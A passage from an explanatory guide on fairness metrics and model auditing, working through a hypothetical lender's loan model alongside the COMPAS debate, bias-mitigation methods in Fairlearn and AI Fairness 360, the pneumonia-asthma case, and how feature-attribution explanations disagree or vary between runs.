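ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, "unequivocally" rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*, citing predictive parity, the third row. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the same data and found no predictive bias by race. ProPublica answered that predictive parity may satisfy a judge, but that the score looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classified as a future criminal.

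Both sides' figures were correct. In Chouldechova's version of the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. The equation also shows how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from this difference in rearrest rates. If a score had the overall precision of 61% in both groups and identified 63% of the defendants in each who were later rearrested, its false positive rates would still be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, compared with the actual 45% and 23%.

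This does not clear COMPAS, because Chouldechova also showed that if defendants with higher risk scores receive stricter penalties, unequal false positive rates mean that black defendants who are never rearrested are treated more harshly, on average, than white defendants who are never rearrested. Northpointe had chosen to equalize the quantity that matters to the score's buyers.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also changed the precision, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on.

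### Settling for approximate equality

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which hardly anybody needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let groups differ by up to five percentage points on precision and both error rates. They found that many combinations of error rates were then possible as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the lender's are 17 points apart.

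A set of decisions that would qualify is not hard to find:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 300 of 400 | 150 of 200 | |
| Defaulters approved | 33 of 200 | 24 of 200 | |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.165 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate equality requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. This is not a contradiction, because "approximately" in their theorem can be quite loose when the tolerance is five points.

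Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in five real datasets, testing whether they could select a given share of people, with 30% of those selected chosen wrongly, and stay within the tolerance. This was possible for a selection of any size among Taiwanese loan customers, where the default rates of men and women differed by 3.3 points. It was never possible for Ukrainian pupils' results in German, where urban and rural pupils differed by 18.4 points. Base rates far from 50% also made it harder.

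This evidence is weaker than it looks because the search program had access to everyone's true outcome and could pick people one by one. Its result shows that a suitable set of people exists, but a lender's model would have to find that set from income, credit history and postcode, and may not be able to.

### Sampling error

The gap of 0.10 in true positive rates comes from 400 repayers in group A and 200 in group B. With other applicants it would have come out differently. Its standard error is

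√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.038

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.03 to 0.17. The lender can be fairly confident that the gap is real. It can't tell whether it is trivial or alarming.

Suppose a subgroup of group B has 20 applicants, of whom 10 would repay, and the model approves 7 of those 10. The true positive rate depends only on the 10 who would repay, so the subgroup's size of 20 overstates the relevant sample. The gap to group A is again 0.10, and approving one more of the 10 would close it. The interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.39, and even that is rough because the formula works badly for so few people.

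An example in Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* shows how a large difference between groups can depend on very few people. It has 18 people in three groups and reports a difference in false positive rates of 1.00, the largest possible. The group with a rate of 0 has only one person whose true outcome is negative, and the group with a rate of 1 has two. Fairlearn recommends printing group sizes next to the metrics, but readers could not tell from the sizes of these two groups, 6 and 4, that the result depends on three people.

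Chance produces larger gaps when there are more groups, because MetricFrame reports the difference between the highest and lowest group by default. Suppose there are ten groups with 20 repayers each, and the model approves every repayer with probability 0.75. Chance alone will then produce a gap of about 0.30 on average. MetricFrame also has methods for confidence intervals. The copy of its documentation on Tessl, an index of software packages, lists them for single groups, differences and ratios. A lender that publishes a gap without an interval omits information readers need to judge how seriously to take it.

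### Intersecting groups

A model that treats groups equally on each attribute can still treat combinations of those attributes unequally. Suppose a lending model assesses applicants who would repay, 100 men and 100 women in each of two groups, A and B. It approves 90 of the men and 60 of the women in group A, and 60 of the men and 90 of the women in group B. The true positive rate is 0.75 for group A, group B, men and women. Only a table of all four combinations shows that the model rejects 40% of the women in group A who would repay.

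If the developer supplies two columns of group memberships, MetricFrame calculates metrics for each combination of groups. The average number of people per combination falls quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with three values each have 243 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average about four in each. MetricFrame returns "NaN" (not a number) for an empty combination, as Fairlearn's *Assessment* shows, but gives no such warning for one with only three people.

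Fairness criteria are also harder to reconcile when groups are defined by combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. Bell and colleagues proved that the largest difference in base rates between these intersecting groups is at least as big as the largest difference between groups defined by a single attribute, and usually bigger. As a result, fewer models come close to satisfying all the criteria.

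### When the lender has no record of group membership

All three toolkits need a column of group memberships, which many organizations do not have. A common workaround is to guess each person's group. Suppose the applicants for the riskier loan are spread across town like the earlier ones, with 300 people from B and 60 from A in the eastern postcodes. The lender could treat everyone there as B and everyone else as A.

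Even though the guess is right for 84% of applicants, the estimated gap can be badly wrong in either direction. If the model approves 60% of A and 40% of B wherever they live, the lender will find selection rates of 57% in the west and 43% in the east, and underestimate the true gap of 0.20 as 0.14. If the model decides by postcode alone, the same true gap requires selection rates of 63% in the west and 32% in the east, and the lender will overestimate it as 0.31. To correct the estimate, the lender would need to know how the model uses postcode, but a lender worried that postcode is a proxy doesn't know that yet.

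### Labels that are themselves biased

Every criterion except demographic parity assumes the recorded outcome is correct. In the COMPAS data, the outcome is a new arrest, which depends on police activity as well as crime. Fairlearn's guide advises developers to check construct validity first, meaning whether a recorded outcome measures what they care about.

Loan records have similar weaknesses. Suppose the lender's collectors write off a loan after one missed payment in the east but after three in the west. By the western rule, 40 of the people in group B whom the model refused would count as repayers. The model would then have approved 140 of group B's 240 repayers, a true positive rate of 0.58. The gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.22, although the model's decisions would be the same.

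No metric could have found this flaw, because the metrics use the same records as the model. A model that reproduced the flawed records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds.

### Reweighing the training data

A developer who wants to reduce a gap between groups can intervene before, during or after training. Bellamy and colleagues recommend choosing based on which of these stages the developer can change. Someone who can't change the data or the training process has to adjust the model's output.

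Reweighing, which AI Fairness 360 includes, changes how much each past case counts in training. Its weight for a combination of group and outcome is the share of cases that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share:

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the lender's records, 60% of people belong to group A, 60% of people repaid, and 40% are group A members who repaid. Each person in that last category therefore gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.9.

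| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 400 | 0.9 | 360 |
| A, defaulted | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| B, repaid | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each group repays, so postcode is less useful to the model as a stand-in for group. The lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision.

However, the weights do not guarantee that the retrained model will approve both groups at equal rates. If group B has lower incomes and income predicts repayment, the model will still approve fewer people from B. The scores can also become less accurate. The weights treat both groups as if they repay equally often, so if the real rates are 67% for A and 50% for B, a score of 0.70 will tend to overestimate repayment for B and underestimate it for A. This may be acceptable to a lender that blames the difference in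 repayment on its collectors, but it is risky for a lender without such an explanation.

### Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient

Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient builds the criterion into the training. The developer chooses a constraint, for example that true positive rates may differ by at most 0.02, and any ordinary learning algorithm that accepts weighted cases. Fairlearn then looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraint. A simplified version with a single penalty λ minimizes

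error rate + λ × (TPR of A − TPR of B − 0.02)

Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient algorithm trains a model, measures the gap between groups, raises the penalty if the gap is too large, and trains again. The increase is exponential in the size of the violation, which gives the algorithm its name.

The penalty translates into weights on individual cases, so the ordinary algorithm needs no information about groups. Approving one more repayer from B removes one error in 1,000 and raises B's true positive rate by 1/200. With λ = 0.1, the gain is 0.001 + 0.1/200 = 0.0015, so this person counts as 1.5 ordinary cases. Approving one more repayer from A also removes an error but widens the gap by 1/400, so the gain is 0.00075 and the weight is 0.75. Defaulters keep a weight of 1. This closely resembles reweighing, except that Fairlearn adjusts the weights until the gap in the model's decisions has closed.

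If λ exceeds 0.4, the weight for A's repayers becomes negative, and refusing them improves the algorithm's result. The final model is usually a random mixture of several models trained along the way, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. An employee explaining a refusal would therefore also have to explain the random draw.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer uses a method by Hardt and colleagues that leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. Suppose 30 people in group B have scores between 0.63 and 0.70, and 20 of them would repay. If the lender lowers the threshold for B to 0.63, it approves 160 of B's 200 repayers, and B's true positive rate rises to 0.80, matching A's.

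Accuracy rises from 80% to 81% because the lender now makes 20 more correct decisions and 10 more wrong ones. But profit falls, which a lender that judged the change by accuracy alone would miss. If the old threshold of 0.70 was the lender's break-even point, one default costs as much as 7/3 good loans bring in. The change adds 20 good loans, but the 10 extra defaults cost as much as 23.3 good loans bring in, a net loss of about three good loans out of 460.

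Equalized odds also requires the lender to approve defaulters at the same rate in both groups. With the lower threshold, 15% of B's defaulters get a loan, compared with 20% of A's. A single threshold for each group may not equalize the rates for both repayers and defaulters, so Hardt and colleagues allow the lender to decide at random for applicants whose scores lie between two thresholds. To match A exactly, the lender would have to approve ten more defaulters from B and no more repayers, deliberately making its decisions about B worse.

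Unlike reweighing and ExponentiatedGradient, the method also requires each applicant's group membership when making a decision. Depending on the law, a lender may not be allowed to use group membership this way.

### What mitigation costs, and whether it lasts

Bellamy and colleagues compared nine methods for reducing bias on three public datasets, each with 25 random splits into training, validation and test data. On the census income data, reweighing improved the fairness metrics without much loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, improved them a lot but lowered accuracy much more than reweighing did. Two methods for equalized odds had little effect. The fairness metrics varied far more between splits than accuracy did, especially on the German Credit data, which has only 1,000 cases.

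That comparison is from 2018, and later findings are mixed. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others on four public-policy problems, in which fairer models lost negligible precision. They suspect that this is easier when an agency can help only a limited number of people and so picks only the clearest cases. The tuned EBM of Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) lost only 0.001 of AUROC. But *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hort and colleagues in which mitigation algorithms were ineffective in a significant number of cases. Overall, the loss in accuracy is probably often small and the benefit unreliable.

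A lender therefore has to run its own comparison, and neither AI Fairness 360 nor Fairlearn makes that easy. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) criticize both in *Aequitas Flow* for leaving data splitting and tuning to other packages. Their extension of Aequitas runs 15 methods through one pipeline, tunes each, and plots fairness against performance, so the user can discard any model that another beats on both measures. It also draws confidence intervals when it compares methods.

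It is harder to tell whether an improvement will hold for new applicants. Random splits, like those Bellamy and colleagues used, test a method on people from the same records, so they don't test how it would perform in a recession or on a new kind of applicant.

Even if nothing else changes, the lender should expect some of the gap to come back. If it sets the thresholds so that both true positive rates are exactly 0.80 on its 600 repayers, the thresholds will fit random variation in that sample, which will be different next year. Each year's sample contributes a standard error of about 0.035, so next year's gap will usually fall between −0.10 and 0.10. Because the original gap was 0.10 and the smaller group has only 200 repayers, the lender can't confirm within a year that the change has worked.

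### Making one group worse off

A lender can also close the gap by raising the threshold for group A. Suppose 54 people in A have scores between 0.70 and 0.78, and 40 of them would repay. If the lender refuses them all, A's true positive rate falls to 0.70 and equal opportunity holds. But 40 people who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in B benefits. Philosophers call this problem with equality the levelling-down objection.

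This problem can also arise without malice. Hardt and colleagues show that moving a group's threshold away from its most profitable value costs little at first, but the cost grows at an increasing rate. The cheapest way to close a gap is therefore usually to move both thresholds a little, so that both groups have the same true positive rate, between 0.70 and 0.80. Optimizing only for profit and parity will routinely deny loans to some people in A who would otherwise have received them.

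One reply is that the criterion can be met in more than one way, so the lender can forbid any change that lowers a group's true positive rate. In this example, doing so would save money. Refusing the 54 people in A forgoes 40 good loans and avoids 14 defaults, a net loss equivalent to about seven good loans, compared with three for lowering B's threshold.

Hardt and colleagues offer a different defence, at least for equalized odds. The model can predict no better for any group than for the group it predicts worst, so a lender that wants to recover its profits has to collect better data about that group. This shifts the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender. The argument is good if better data exist and the lender is willing to pay for them, but until then the 40 borrowers share the burden.

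The objection is weaker when the number of loans is fixed. If the lender can make only 520, every additional loan to B means one fewer for A. A's loss therefore benefits B, though people may still disagree about whether this redistribution is fair.

Where the number isn't fixed, the worst-off group's rate may be a better target than the gap. Fairlearn's guide suggests reporting the worst performance across groups when the aim is a minimum standard for everyone, and MetricFrame has a function for it. Refusing the 54 people leaves the lowest true positive rate at 0.70, while lowering B's threshold raises it to 0.80.

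## Finding model errors, data flaws and hidden bias

Group metrics help a lender only if it knows which groups to compare and trusts its records. A model can also make errors for people in groups that nobody thought to compare, or because of anomalies in the data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

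The researchers got their warning from a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real when the researchers asked about it. They considered asthma so dangerous in combination with pneumonia that patients with both usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. The care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

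A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the care that had made them appear low-risk. Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care, so predicting a low risk for asthmatics made the model more accurate.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing the feature, but they could not check for similar problems that the rules had missed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

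In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained and tested an early version of the EBM on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its AUROC on the test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the effect was visible in one of 56 graphs that a doctor could look through. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not recognized. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues quantified these effects in pneumonia data from 1989. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

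With a readable model, clinicians can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma adds risk. Deleting it gives an asthmatic the same score as an otherwise identical patient, which is probably still too low. Redrawing it requires knowing how asthmatics would fare if they were sent home. That information isn't in the records because hospitals didn't send them home, and doing so to collect it would be unethical. Clinicians can therefore use the graph to find the problem, but they need medical judgement to correct it.

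Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. The lender could have the same problem if its staff phoned borrowers with short credit histories before every payment. Those borrowers would default less, the model would rate them as safe, and the lender might stop the calls.

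### Data flaws that show up as odd curves

The pneumonia data had another flaw. The heart rate curve was high at very low and very high rates, as expected, but it was also raised and perfectly flat across the normal range. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125, and that 91% had a rate of zero. Staff had apparently not recorded normal heart rates, and the dataset coded the blanks as 0.

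The model gave −0.04 points for a heart rate of 0 and +0.22 for a normal one, in log-odds. The same healthy patient's predicted odds of death would therefore be about 30% higher at a hospital that recorded the normal rate instead of 0. Boosted trees or a neural network would probably make a similar mistake, because they too have to estimate the risk for normal rates from the extremes on either side, but in an EBM people can see the mistake. Chen and colleagues repaired the curve by hand, setting the whole normal range to about the value at zero, though they would have preferred to have the true heart rates.

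Suppose a lender's software stores a blank income as 0, and most of the blanks belong to existing customers whose salaries the lender already sees in their accounts. These customers repay reliably, so the model learns an income curve that adds points to the credit score at 0. An applicant who truly has no income then gets those points too.

Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into a test. If values are missing completely at random, people with a missing value should be no riskier than average, so the curve's value for "missing" should be close to 0. The test divides that value by its standard error and rejects randomness if the result is too large. In simulations with 20% or 30% of values missing at random, it raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets. Little's test, the standard method, did so in 5.5% to 7%, which is close to the rate expected of a test at the 5% level. When values were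 not missing at random, Little's test detected this in every dataset, while the new test missed about one in ten. The new test's advantage is that the reader can see the missing group on the graph.

Other oddities come from decisions people made. Lengerich and colleagues searched EBM curves for sudden jumps and for places where risk falls when it should rise. They used three versions of a database from one hospital system's intensive care units, covering three decades. In the newest version, the risk of death peaks at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, then drops sharply at severe levels. Doctors used continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, more often at those severe levels. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients just below the usual cutoff might also benefit from it. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out over the years,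 but one at 80 remains.

In the 2022 slides, Caruana advises readers to "beware of jumps at round numbers" because they nearly always come from human behaviour or policy. This is good advice, but EBM curves consist of small steps, and many surprises in a model are just noise. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how many surprises also appear in new data. They trained eight models, including two EBMs, on data from a stroke trial and had the language model GPT-6 Astra query them and list every relationship a doctor would not expect. Of 601 such relationships, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. Among the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% held. The asthma story is famous partly because doctors could explain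 it, and most odd curves will not lead to a similar discovery.

A model with few features isn't necessarily safer for finding patterns in the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models of this kind can miss patterns and be unfair to rare subpopulations.

### Fitting a tree to the model's mistakes

Error analysis, a component of Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, marks each of a model's predictions as right or wrong, then fits a small decision tree that predicts the mistakes from the features. Each branch of the tree describes a slice, or set of similar cases, and the dashboard shows the slice's error rate and its share of all errors.

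The lender's model for the riskier loan makes 200 mistakes among 1,000 applicants. Suppose the tree splits first on credit history and then on postcode:

| Slice | Applicants | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History under two years, eastern postcode | 80 | 44 | 55% | 22% |
| History under two years, western postcode | 120 | 36 | 30% | 18% |
| History of two years or more | 800 | 120 | 15% | 60% |

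The lender would make fewer errors on the 80 people in the first slice if it reversed the model's decisions. The overall error rate of 20% and the error rates for each feature alone would not have shown this as clearly, and nobody had to suspect the combination of features in advance.

The 55% is probably too high, however, because the tree tried many possible splits and kept those that separated errors best, which favours slices where errors were high by chance. The lender should fit the tree on half of its cases and measure the error rates on the other half. The tree also treats refusing a reliable borrower the same as approving a defaulter, unless the developer gives it only one kind of mistake.

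### Auditing the lender step by step

Suppose the lender uses boosted trees for these loans. The audit starts with the records, because flaws in them would distort all the later steps. A developer trains an EBM on the records and reviews its curves with someone from the loan desk, who may know why an income of 0 raises an applicant's score. The curves describe only the EBM, so a strange dip is only a reason to check the boosted trees for the same pattern.

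Next, the lender computes group metrics and finds that the model approves 80% of reliable borrowers in group A and 70% in group B. The error tree could easily miss this difference because the model's overall error rate is 20% in both groups, so a first split on group membership would not separate higher-error cases from lower-error ones.

The tree can help locate the gap, though. The lender counts the reliable borrowers inside and outside the worst slice:

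| | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| History under two years, eastern postcode | 2 of 8 | 8 of 40 |
| Everyone else | 318 of 392 | 132 of 160 |
| All reliable borrowers | 320 of 400 | 140 of 200 |

Outside the slice, the model approves 81% of reliable borrowers in group A and 83% in group B, so the gap disappears. Inside it, the model refuses most reliable borrowers from both groups, but the slice contains a fifth of group B's reliable borrowers and only a fiftieth of group A's. Changing group B's threshold would close the overall gap but still leave most of the reliable borrowers in the slice without a loan.

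The model may not use postcode even though the slice's description includes "eastern", because eastern applicants might simply have lower incomes. Interventional attributions can show whether it does. Suppose they average −0.12 for postcode and −0.10 for credit history among the 38 reliable borrowers whom the model refused in this slice. This would show that the model uses postcode heavily. Across all 1,000 applicants, postcode's average attribution is only 0.02 in size, so the usual bar chart would have put it near the bottom.

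To test whether postcode is a proxy for group membership, the lender first checks how well it predicts an applicant's group. Guessing by postcode is right for 84% of applicants, while guessing A for everybody is right for 60%. The lender then retrains the model without postcode. If accuracy stays at 80% and group B's true positive rate rises to 0.77, postcode was adding to the gap without improving the decisions, and the lender would struggle to defend using it. If accuracy drops to 77%, postcode carries some real information about repayment, and the lender has to decide whether that justifies the gap. If neither number changes, other features probably carry the same information as postcode. The lender can check this by training a separate model to predict group membership from income and credit history.

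None of these steps tests whether the repayment records are fair. An auditor has to ask the collectors whether they write off eastern loans sooner, just as the pneumonia researchers had to ask the doctors.

### Why a low attribution for a protected attribute proves little

A small attribution for the group column does not rule out unequal selection rates. If the lender gave the model this column, the boosted trees might barely use it because postcode already contains most of the same information. Group membership would then get an attribution near 0, while the selection rates would remain 60% and 40%. The lender currently withholds the column, so its interventional attribution is 0 by construction, regardless of the model's decisions.

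Averages also hide effects on small groups. If a model lowered the scores of 30 women in group B by 0.20 and treated everyone else equally, group membership would have an average attribution of only 0.006.

A large attribution does not prove harm either. A model could use group membership to add points for group B to compensate for overzealous collectors. The lender might still break the law by using the attribute that way, even if nobody is worse off.

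### Looking for a problem nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help users find a shortcut they don't already suspect. They trained image models on data with a planted shortcut. In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age could rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with it.

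When the researchers knew what to look for, the explanations were fairly good at revealing visible shortcuts. For tagged X-rays, the heat maps of important pixels had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. The maps were much less reliable for the blur. They could also easily have led a user to blame a sound model, because their similarity to the tag-only map was still 0.46 to 0.61 when the model ignored the tag. On images without a tag, which may be all that an unsuspecting user looks at, the methods gave no conclusive sign of a problem.

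Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a model that classifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad produces heat maps, TCAV measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects the output, and influence functions pick out the training images that mattered most. The median ratings were:

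| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were slightly more cautious about the flawed model than people who saw none, but no group rejected it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. Influence functions didn't help, because people who saw them gave the sound and flawed models the same rating.

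*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective in the same setting. It is also unclear how far the result carries over from image networks to loan data. A SHAP chart lists every column by name, so a developer would probably notice a large attribution for "hospital number" even without having suspected it. To recognize that "postcode" could be a source of bias, though, a reader still has to know who lives in each area.

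Liu and Yang provide newer evidence on tabular data, using GPT-6 Astra instead of a human investigator. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a subgroup whose predicted risk was too low or a risk factor whose effect was reversed, as in the asthma example. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. All three failures involved the smallest reversed effect.

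This result is far better than the one for image explanations, but the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the planted flaws were large. A script written for those three kinds found all 24. The language model also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Across all runs, 60% of the checkable reports failed the check, mostly because they described real but small steps, and 15% described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A lender could use such an auditor to suggest slices and features to test, as long as a program tests each suggestion before anyone acts on it.

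### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

An accurate explanation can still leave people unaware that a model is unfair. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues had more than 160 crowd workers judge the fairness of predictions about reoffending, each with one of four kinds of explanation. Some kinds were better at exposing a problem with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. People's prior views about algorithms also affected their judgements. If an auditor shows a panel only one kind of explanation, the panel's judgement may therefore depend on which kind it is.

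*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the lender's problem because it compares bias through a protected feature with bias through a proxy. Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. In both cases, people who saw explanations tended to agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants about the bias and about the link between the proxy and the protected feature helped with the indirect bias. An employee who reviews the lender's refusals should therefore see the count of who lives in the east next to the attribution for postcode.

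People who notice something suspicious in a model's explanation may still override the model in the wrong cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to predict people's occupations from short biographies with the help of a model. Participants overrode the model more often when the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, and followed it more often when the explanation highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell the model's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

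## When explanations disagree or mislead

When an employee of the lender explains a refusal with two methods, the explanations will often differ. A single method can also give different explanations on different runs, and even an exact explanation can mislead.

### Methods that contradict each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things.

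Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six metrics. Take the refused applicant whose SHAP attributions were −0.10 for income, −0.06 for postcode and −0.04 for credit history. Suppose LIME gives her −0.09 for postcode, −0.05 for income and +0.02 for credit history. Comparing all three features gives:

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 1 |
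| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation of the two rankings | 0.50 |

Feature agreement is perfect here only because there are no other features to choose from. The paper's COMPAS results have a milder version of this problem because they compare the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

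The comparison covered LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, the slopes of a model's output with respect to its inputs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, which has 20 features. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

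Explanations sometimes disagree because they measure different things. SHAP compares an applicant with the background data, while a gradient describes how a small change in a feature would affect the model's output, so a feature with a SHAP attribution of 0 may still have the steepest gradient. An employee who sees the two disagree may not yet have decided which one to report.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time and the Gradient × Input method 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it came out, and another third were that one explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition is a bad habit in a bias audit, because the explanation that exposes an unexpected proxy may be the one that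 looks wrong.

In the paper's headline result, 12 of 14 people (86%) either described arbitrary rules of thumb for resolving disagreements or described no way of resolving them. The other two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 follow-up, proposes training models so that explainers agree more. The employee would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, though two methods can still agree on the wrong feature.

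### Explanations that change from run to run

Users of KernelSHAP often draw their background data at random, and a new draw can change the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the case being explained fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different 100 background cases, the sample size SHAP's tutorials commonly use. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. The problem was much smaller on German Credit, where the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

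The attributions themselves hardly changed between runs, but small changes can reorder features. If income has an attribution of −0.051 and credit history −0.049, a shift of 0.003 in either is enough to swap their ranks. Almost no pair of runs on any dataset exceeded Hwang and colleagues' benchmark for random disagreement when measured by numerical distance, but many did when measured by the top three features. On the Give Me Some Credit data, explanations for several types of model varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

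One remedy is to replace the random sample with a summary of the data, made by clustering similar cases. This made the runs agree much better with each other, but it did so by comparing borrowers with a different population. On the same credit data, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full background by more than the random benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

A lender with boosted trees can avoid most of this noise by using TreeSHAP with a saved background sample. With a neural network, it could run SHAP several times and record how often each feature ranks first, as Hwang and colleagues recommend. This is slow, since explaining predictions for 9,000 borrowers once took them about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

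Explanations can also differ between nearly identical applicants. Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME 1 out of 5 for stability under small changes to the input, and SHAP 4. But some instability is correct. If the lender's trees split at an income of 28,000, applicants with incomes of 27,900 and 28,100 may have quite different scores, and faithful explanations of those scores have to differ too.

Explanations can also vary because the models themselves differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports training 50 models on the same data with different random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and in the worst pair either feature was about equally likely to rank higher. Better sampling cannot fix this, because the differences are in the models. If the lender's data records pay as both yearly income and monthly salary, one model may rely on the first and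 another on the second. A ranking can stay the same across seeds only if it ties the two columns, and then it is not faithful to each model.

Hwang and colleagues found that on small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on large datasets it changed them less. The main reason given to the refused applicant may therefore depend on a random number that had no effect on the decision.

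### What an exact attribution leaves open

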